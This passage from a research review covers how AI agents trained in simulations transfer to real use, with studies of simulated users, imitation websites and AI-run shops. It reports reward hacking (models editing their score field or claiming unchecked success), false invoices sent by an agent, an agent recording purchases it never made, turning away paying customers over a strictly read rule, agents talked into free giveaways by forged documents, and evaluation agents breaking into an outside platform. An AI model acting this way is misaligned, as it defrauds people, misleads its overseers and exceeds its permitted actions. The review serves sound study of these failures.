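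They instead limited how fast the policy could beat the tail. With this limit, 97% of the power in the tail's movement in simulation lay in the range they had measured, compared with 44% without it. The penalty on large actions in *Virtual-Taobao* served the same purpose. Both methods keep the policy close to the only actions for which the source and target are assumed to share a mechanism.

The problem is harder to spot in a simulator that is itself a neural network. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined one for a four-legged robot. The simulator's published training data contained 200 seconds of walking and no falls. Singh trained 18 copies of the simulator further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. A simulator can therefore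 become better at prediction and worse for training, perhaps because a policy in training tries many movements that nobody recorded. Singh tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator rather than on a robot, so the results don't show how they would perform on hardware.

One remedy is to train the simulator on the policy's own failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a learned simulator predicted that a cube would stick to a robot arm even when the gripper had missed it. The researchers ran the resulting planner, added its failures to the simulator's training data, and trained the planner again. With one of the two simulators they tried, success on hard tasks rose from 67% to 85%. These tests also took place in simulation. Training on failures corrects only the errors a policy has already encountered, and the paper does not establish when new ones will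 appear.

### Mistaking a correlate for a cause

An agent can learn the wrong cause even when the simulator is accurate. Researchers call this causal confusion in policies that learn by imitation. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrated it in 2019 with a car that has a brake light on its dashboard. In recordings of a human driver, the light is on almost every moment the driver is braking, so it predicts braking better than a pedestrian in the road does. A policy trained on these recordings may learn to brake when the light is on. When that policy drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking.

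More recordings of the same kind won't correct this, because the light will still come on whenever the driver brakes. The imitator needs an intervention, such as someone switching the light on by hand. De Haan and colleagues let it test different explanations by driving or by asking an expert what to do.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on a pole-balancing task with misleading inputs. An algorithm that ignored those inputs removed at least 99.8% of the performance gap they caused. But its designers had built it to ignore them, so the result doesn't show that an agent could have worked out which inputs to ignore.

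The best-known example in a game is CoinRun, in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had experimented freely, but reaching the end and getting the coin had always happened together, so it couldn't learn from experience which one earned the reward.

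Later work confirmed the result and made it more precise. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of test levels, while a program that moved right at random got it in 56%, so little of the agent's score came from seeking the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help improved its performance, but methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after it had made a mistake.

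The 2021 study found that varying the coin's position in training reduces the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere. The designers had to know that the coin's position mattered, but they didn't have to train the agent on every possible position.

### Whether games teach anything useful elsewhere

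Unlike CoinRun agents, which are expected only to play their game, language models have many other abilities that training on games might improve. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a language model by having it play against itself in simple games such as Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Its scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests rose, although it had not practised any mathematics problems. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues used games such as Snake to train a model that can process images, and the model improved at mathematics problems with pictures.

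These are gains in general skill. Liu and colleagues link theirs to habits such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values, which are useful in both poker and mathematics. The tests didn't measure whether any causal fact from a game held elsewhere, and there is no reason to expect that knowing the effect of a bet in Kuhn poker would help a model predict how real customers would respond to a discount. A mathematics test also has no mechanism that could differ from the game's, as real friction differs from simulated friction. The model only has to reason correctly from the information in the question.

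Hickok's robot arm shows how an agent can combine general skill with particular causal knowledge. On 60 simulated tasks, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 35% of the time when it controlled the arm's movements directly, and it completed only 1 of 12 tasks that involved putting a single object in a bin. Galaxea 0.5, which had trained on simulated demonstrations with this arm, succeeded on 53% of the 60 tasks. When GPT-6.1 Sol handled the planning and placing and Galaxea 0.5 handled the grasping, they succeeded on 85%. On the real arm, the pair placed one object next to another in 8 of 9 attempts, compared with 2 of 9 for Galaxea 0.5 alone. Over all 45 real tasks, the pair succeeded 29 times and Galaxea 0.5 alone succeeded 24 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

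## Language-model agents trained with simulated users and software

Most language-model agents use software, such as websites and order databases, and many also deal with people. Developers often simulate both for training. The software may be an imitation website, and the simulated user is a program, usually another language model, that plays the person.

Real websites are poorly suited to training agents. In tests for *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of imitation websites, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one set designed for live sites, and changes to the sites had made 22% of another set obsolete. Many useful tasks, such as sending emails and booking flights, are also unsafe for an untrained agent to attempt from someone's real account. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe browser agents that Microsoft trained to do these tasks. They built six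 imitation sites, including an email service and a calendar, where they could reset the database after each attempt and check exactly what the agent had changed. A simulated user supplied missing details and made follow-up requests.

Recruiting real people is slow and expensive, and few would put up with thousands of conversations with an agent that is still learning.

### The user as part of the mechanism

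In a conversation, the agent acts by replying, and the user's next message is part of the effect. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, therefore treat the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what happens next. Let o_t be the conversation up to the user's message number t, and a_t the assistant's reply. The user then determines

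P(o_{t+1} | o_t, do(a_t))

A simulated user replaces the whole mechanism that produces a real user's messages. In a selection diagram, an S-node would point at the user's next message, a step that repeats throughout the conversation.

Suh and colleagues note that role-playing language models tend to be predictable, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. For example, if the snack shop's agent asks which order has gone wrong, a simulated customer may give the order number, date and email address in one polite message, but a real customer may write "the one from last week". An agent trained only with simulated customers like this one has had no practice in finding an order from a vague description.

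### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters by training copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user. They kept everything else the same, including the two language models that scored each conversation from 0 to 10. The simulated user had a goal, such as making a text more concise. The scoring models were given this goal, but the assistant wasn't. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges, and training rewarded the assistant for high scores.

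All four simulated users came from the same language model:

- The first received instructions to role-play a person with a certain goal, which is the most common method.
- The second also role-played, but began with a real person's opening message.
- The third role-played with a persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.
- The fourth had further training on the users' side of real conversations from WildChat, a large public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

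The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. At each turn, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. The study compared three assistants: the starting one, the one trained with the basic role-player, and the one trained with the simulator fitted to real conversations.

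The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the starting assistant and 57.3% against the role-player's assistant, and the uncertainty ranges for both figures lie above 50%.

Suh and colleagues also tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations held out of the training data. Other language models judged the replies against a checklist for each task.

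| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins against starting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fitted to real conversations | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real opening messages and personas narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The fitted simulator may have had an advantage on WildBench, because the benchmark and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat users. The user study had no such overlap, so its smaller gain is better evidence about people in general, though only for writing tasks.

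Using larger and newer models as role-players with personas did not significantly improve the assistant. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. The assistant did improve with a larger fitted simulator, meeting 60.7% of checklist items when the simulator had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. About four-fifths of the gain came from the increase from 14 billion to 32 billion.

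The assistant trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the fitted simulator didn't differ significantly on mathematics or coding. The largest differences were in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). Suh and colleagues suggest that because mathematics problems tend to have a correct answer, success depends mostly on the assistant's problem-solving and little on the user's reactions, so an unrealistic simulated user does less damage.

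The researchers also paired each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. Scores here run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator, from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

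The fitted simulators revealed a difference between the two trained assistants that a developer testing only with the basic role-player would have missed. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator also did better than the one trained with real opening messages, and when a fitted simulator played the user, that gap grew as conversations got longer. Suh and colleagues propose such cross-tests as a cheap substitute for a user study. The tests are useful for comparing assistants but can still overstate progress. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points above the starting assistant with both fitted simulators, yet people in the writing study didn't prefer it, and it may have learned to write what the automatic judges score highly.

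Like any model built from records, a fitted simulator is also less reliable for cases its records don't cover. WildChat contains people's responses to particular assistants in 2023 and 2024. As training changes the assistant's replies, the simulator must predict reactions to replies unlike those in its data, just as *Virtual-Taobao* had to predict reactions to unusual actions. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes.

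### Simulated customers and real ones

In customer service, a simulated user has to follow a more detailed script that specifies which order to change and which facts to reveal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people, who role-played all 165 shop and airline tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran 31 simulated users through the same tasks with the same agent.

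They rated each simulator on an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four compare its behaviour with people's: its style, how much information it gives at once, how it handles uncertainty, and how it reacts when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares ratings of the agent. For each behaviour, with rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

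100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7.

The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulated customers were generally too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A developer relying on the simulator with the highest rate would expect about 22% of tasks to fail, when about 36% fail with people.

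Training a simulator on real conversations didn't solve the problem in this study. Four models designed to imitate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. One of these, UserLM-8B, had trained on WildChat users' messages, much like Suh and colleagues' best simulator, but it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rates to these models' difficulty following complex instructions. Training on open-ended chats may therefore help a model simulate someone seeking writing help without preparing it to play a customer with a specific complaint.

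Telling a simulator about its faults didn't work well either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some of the model's behaviour became more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports better results from an automated search. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates personas, and the search favoured versions whose conversations resembled real ones and covered a wide range of human behaviour. For customer service, the search used 495 real conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. The resulting instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message and answering only one question at a time, were more specific than "be impatient". Annotators thought these simulated customers were human 80.4% of the time, about the same as for real people,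 compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator.

The researchers then trained one agent on conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the first. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%. With only about 120 chats per agent, the difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance, and the evidence on unwanted actions is only a little stronger. The direction of these results agrees with Suh and colleagues' larger study. Like domain randomization for robots, this method trains an agent on varied conditions, but it bases the variation on data from real people instead of a designer's guess.

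### Which people a simulated user represents

Real customers also differ from each other. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. They chose tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%.

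With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the rate was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore roughly right for the White speakers but too high for the Black speakers.

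Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of this pattern probably arises because the researchers sorted tasks by just five simulated runs, and an agent that failed a task five times might well succeed on a sixth attempt with the same simulated user. The small number of runs can't explain the gap between the two groups of Americans, because everyone drew from the same tasks.

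An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Text world models

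*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats both simulated users and simulated software as text world models. Such a model takes the current state and a possible action and predicts, in text, what happens next. Depending on the task, the prediction may be a web page, the output of a command or a customer's reply.

Developers build these models in two main ways. They can have a language model predict each result directly, with or without further training on records of real interactions. Or they can have it write a program, such as a working imitation of a website, and then run it. A program gives more reproducible results and enforces rules more strictly. Direct prediction is more flexible, but its predictions may contradict each other, for example by showing an item still in the basket after confirming its purchase.

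Small prediction errors matter more in long tasks. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments such as ALFWorld. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would predict 50 steps in a row correctly only about 61% of the time.

Developers can check simulated software more directly than simulated people, because nobody can return a real customer to the same state of mind to try a different reply. For *MCP-Persona* (2026), researchers took 50 recorded interactions with tools from Lark, an office application. They reconstructed the situation before each action in the simulated tool and compared its response with the real one. Simulated tools based only on the documentation gave generic error messages. When the researchers also used data on how the real tools behaved, the text of the responses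 was roughly three times as similar to the originals. The comparison is close to the test that Rubenstein and colleagues' definition requires, because it matches both the starting state and the action.

### Four kinds of gap

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between training and real use into four kinds borrowed from robotics.

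| Part of the environment | Typical difference in real use |
|---|---|
| Observation | People make typing errors or write in other languages |
| Action | Several available tools have similar names or functions |
| Transition | A tool times out or returns incomplete data |
| Reward | Delays and fees matter, as well as correct answers |

Liu and colleagues' main example is an observation gap. Many tools accept only English values, so an agent that gets a request in Chinese may choose the right tool but fill in a Chinese word that the tool rejects. In results they cite from an earlier study, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% for English requests to 28.5% for Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

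This gap is relatively easy to correct for when the tools work the same way for everyone. If a third of a shop's customers write in Chinese and the rest in English, and their requests are otherwise similar to those in the test, GPT-5's expected error rate is ⅔ × 13.5% + ⅓ × 28.5% = 18.5%. This is the same calculation as reweighting a medical trial by age. A transition gap is harder to correct for, because tests with tools that never time out don't show what the agent will do when a tool does.

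τ-bench shows how large a reward gap can be. Its automatic check compares the final database with one correct answer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. They judged 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent trained to pass the check could therefore improve its score without serving customers better, even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones.

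Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization for language-model agents but don't test it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) develops such a method, which varies the wording of requests, the list of available tools and details that affect the reward.

### From imitation websites to live ones

Training on imitation websites can improve performance on real ones. Over five months, 57 volunteers worked with coding agents to build the 153 imitation sites in *WebHarbor*. Human reviewers compared each site with the original and tried its tasks. In an early check of 26 sites, they found visual defects in 13 and broken or overly simple functions in 14. The coding agents had often overlooked these problems.

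*WebHarbor* then trained a small agent on 2,288 tasks from these sites. An earlier project, OpenWebRL, had trained an agent on 2,102 tasks on live websites. Both agents started from the same model and were trained with the same method.

| Test | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on imitation sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
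| WebArena (separately built test sites) | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |

The team kept all the WebVoyager sites out of training, so at least some of what the agent learned worked on unfamiliar live sites. The evidence that imitation sites are better than live ones for training is weaker, because the live-site scores for the other two agents come from OpenWebRL's own report, and websites may have changed since then. The comparison also leaves out invalid attempts, such as those a site blocked. Only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks were valid for all three agents.

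The two agents also practised different tasks. About a third of *WebHarbor*'s tasks require logging in, and a similar share make lasting changes, such as placing an order. The agent trained on the imitation sites may have done better on WebArena because it could safely practise such tasks there, which live sites rarely allow.

These sites are a favourable case for transfer because a click on "add to basket" has much the same effect on many shopping sites, and reviewers can check that effect against the original site. *WebHarbor* isn't designed to reproduce how demand responds to prices, so an agent trained on it could learn how to change a price on a seller's page but not whether to change it. The team also replaced some features, such as interactive maps, with simpler or static versions, so an agent can learn less from them.

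Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 points higher on *WebHarbor*'s imitations of the WebVoyager sites than on the live sites, partly because nothing blocked them on the imitations. The agents ranked in the same order on both, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

Less elaborate simulations have also produced gains:

- *AutoWebWorld* (2026) used automatically generated websites. Its agent completed 27.4% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 5.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model. Its success varied from about 7% on one site to 60% on another.
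- *WebWorld* (2026) used a text world model in place of websites. Training on 8,000 successful attempts raised an agent's score by 10.9 points on WebArena and 9.9 on MiniWoB++, a set of simple browser tasks. Researchers built both tests, so they don't measure transfer to live sites.
- *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that checking synthetic websites for faults before training raised success on three outside tests by 6.2 to 16.5 points, compared with training on unchecked sites. The full method also changed the rewards, so checking may not account for the whole gain.

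A simulation can teach a useful habit by being unrealistic. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained an agent with a simulated search engine designed to leave details out of its result summaries. The agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. Another agent, trained with a live search engine, went down to 1.5 because real summaries often contained enough information. The first agent scored 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of collecting information, while the second scored 45.6%. The habit of opening more pages, learned from poor summaries, still helped the first agent find complete answers, though it would lead the agent to open pages unnecessarily when a real summary already answers the question.

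### When shortcuts carry over

Training can also teach agents behavior that their developers don't want to carry over to the real world. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments from 2026 in which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues planted flaws in four training environments. In one, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and models learned to judge a request by its style. In another, models graded their own answers and learned to claim success when checks were rare. A third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and a fourth let models edit the field that recorded their score. Models learned to exploit all four kinds of flaw without being told to cheat.

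The researchers then tested whether a model that had learned one exploit would use or discover another, and according to IBM Research, models generally did both. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" that had learned to cheat also made the student cheat more. IBM's account includes no figures for either result. The researchers moved models between tasks they had designed to be exploitable, so the results are better evidence that shortcuts can spread than of how often shortcuts would appear in ordinary work.

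The exploits often appeared alongside real improvements at the task, so they are easy to miss when the score is rising. The remedy depends on whether the link the model learned is causal. Writing style was only correlated with harmfulness in training, so mixing the styles would break the link, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But editing the score field did raise the reward, and a model that experimented more would only become surer of that. Developers have to remove this causal link from the environment, for example by keeping the score where the model can't change it.

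## Reports from agents acting outside the test environment

Controlled experiments are rare once agents start real work, so most of the evidence comes from case reports, in which a company or a journalist describes what an agent did in one place. A case report can prove that something is possible, and one shop that loses money refutes the claim that AI-run shops always make money. The report is much weaker evidence about why the shop lost money, because usually nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison, and the operators often changed several things at once. Companies and newspapers also choose which cases to publish, and they are less likely to choose uneventful ones.

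Many of these reports are about shops. Andon Labs, the company that published *Vending-Bench*, also helps run real businesses managed by AI agents.

### A simulated year and a real fridge

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Its score is its final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol was fourth with $9,619. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

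In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), agents based on the company's Claude models ran real shops in its offices. The first was a small fridge in San Francisco with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Part of this shop was still simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

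The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, the steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It raised a price because of high demand only once, and it kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even though the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

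For the second phase, Anthropic moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. It also added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, and another agent that designed merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely lost money in a given week.

With so many changes, nobody can tell from the profits how much each one contributed. Anthropic thinks procedures were among the most useful changes, especially making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The manager agent's contribution is doubtful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic says the business may have made money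 in spite of the manager.

The staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from easier customers. If so, the improvement would be smaller in an office where the machine was new.

### What customers talked the agents into

In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a Claudius vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks, according to an account by its columnist Joanna Stern that To Vima republished. The first version again used Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a few people could message it, but it became easier to manipulate once nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. After another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also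 bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, the newsroom got the second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and the manager agent. It refused discounts for a while. Then a journalist presented a forged company document and minutes of a fictitious board meeting, which supposedly suspended the manager's authority and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything became free again.

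| Shop | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first phase | Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money overall |
| Anthropic, second phase | Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, with manager and merchandise agents | Few weeks with a loss |
| Newsroom, first version | Sonnet 3.7 | More than $1,000 in the red |
| Newsroom, second version | Sonnet 4.5, with manager agent | Held its prices, then gave everything away |

The newsroom trial is a better comparison than the one between Anthropic's two phases because the same journalists dealt with both versions. But they used the second version after a week's practice on the first. They were also trying to break the machine, as Anthropic had intended, so the trial provides little evidence about how an ordinary office would treat it.

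The agents may have understood prices despite these failures. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of Claudius's customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. In the simulation, the price affects sales, but in the real shops, customers' messages also affected the price. Their influence doesn't change how a given price affects sales, so the agent's knowledge of that effect could be correct, but it undermines any policy that relies on the agent to hold the price it has chosen.

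### What the simulator lacked

The original *Vending-Bench* used a sales formula in place of customers, so the agent never faced customers who could argue with it. Andon Labs used what it learned from its real vending machines to make the second version harder, and it created a separate version with competing machines.

| Part of a real business | Added to the simulation later? |
|---|---|
| Suppliers that overcharge or swap the goods | Yes |
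| Late deliveries and suppliers that close | Yes |
| Customers who demand refunds | Yes |
| Competing sellers | Yes, in *Vending-Bench Arena* |
| Customers who haggle or forge documents | Not among the listed changes |
| Finding customers in the first place | Not among the listed changes |
| Hiring and managing staff | Not among the listed changes |

Adding a mechanism to a simulation lets agents practice with it, but the simulated version may still behave differently from the real one. In *Arena*, the rivals are other language models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. An agent could learn from such a run that rivals react to its prices and that their promises are unreliable. But a real shop across the street might match a discount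 faster or slower than these models do, so a selection diagram would still need an S-node at the rival's price.

The missing mechanisms probably matter less for a vending machine than for a larger business. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs and helped create *Vending-Bench*, said in June 2026 that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". He doubts that people could now do much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his view that agents do best in simple operations and that his company's café and retail store are messier. Petersson has a commercial interest in saying that the vending machine did well, but little reason to exaggerate the difficulties of the café and store.

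Lichtenberg describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests that it was harder to fool than the agents in the newsroom. But under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

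### The same café in three reports

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity, internet and permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May 12, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. It bought too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it too late for the café to serve sandwiches.

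Three days later, PYMNTS covered the café's first two weeks under a much more positive title, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the day's revenue.

All three reports could be accurate. Curious visitors may have filled the café at first, and its operators blamed the early losses on setup costs. But someone who read only one of the reports could have misjudged how Mona was doing. The later figures are better evidence about the business, although they don't show whether a human manager would have attracted more customers to the same place.

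*KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September 2026, though its staff were content. The shop's agent had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten its own written policy and dismissed the employee only after being reminded of it.

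### Several businesses under the same rules

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* improves on single cases by having three models start five real online businesses each. Every business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
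| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too strictly. All 12 sales came through Google's advertisements. Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. *Vending-Bench 2* doesn't test whether a model can advertise, interpret delivery rules or turn clicks into purchases.

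Three days is a short time to build a business, and many human founders would also have lost money. An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, was even shorter. It gave the model a phone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The same model multiplied its money by about 19 in *Vending-Bench 2*, but there it had a year and a different kind of business.

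The trials also revealed behaviour that sales figures would not show. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had 72 hours and $300 each to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it started sending strangers invoices for work it had never done. The seven agents' false invoices totalled $12,431, and the researchers cancelled them.

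AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* describes a contest in which four agents sold merchandise online, and all of them made a profit. Claude Opus 4 made $126 from 24 orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that lost money in Anthropic's first shop, made $68 from eight. The profits were tiny, and some buyers may have ordered because they were following the contest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made money in one real business and lost it in another, so neither result alone shows how it performs in real businesses generally.

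### From practice exercises to real software

In computer security, by contrast, developers test agents by having them look for a flaw in a program, often one that somebody planted or that experts already know about. This program can be an exact copy of one that people use. If its settings also match, it responds to the same input in the same way in the exercise and in real use, so a selection diagram needs no S-node at the program's response.

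Exercises and real projects can still differ in other ways, including how common flaws are. Suppose an agent correctly flags 90% of flawed files and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If half the files in an exercise are flawed, about 95% of its warnings will be right. If one file in 100 is flawed in a real project, only about 15% will be right, although the agent's skill hasn't changed. A developer can correct for this by reweighting, as with the snack shop's customers, but needs a rough idea of how common flaws are in real projects.

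Agents now find real security flaws in large numbers. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws recorded by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Fixes have come more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

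Abilities that agents use in a test can also work on systems outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

None of this shows that an agent with a higher exercise score will find more real flaws. To test that, researchers would have to give many agents both the exercises and the same set of real programs, then compare the agents' rankings on the two, as they do with simulated and real robots.

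### A hypothesis about software and people

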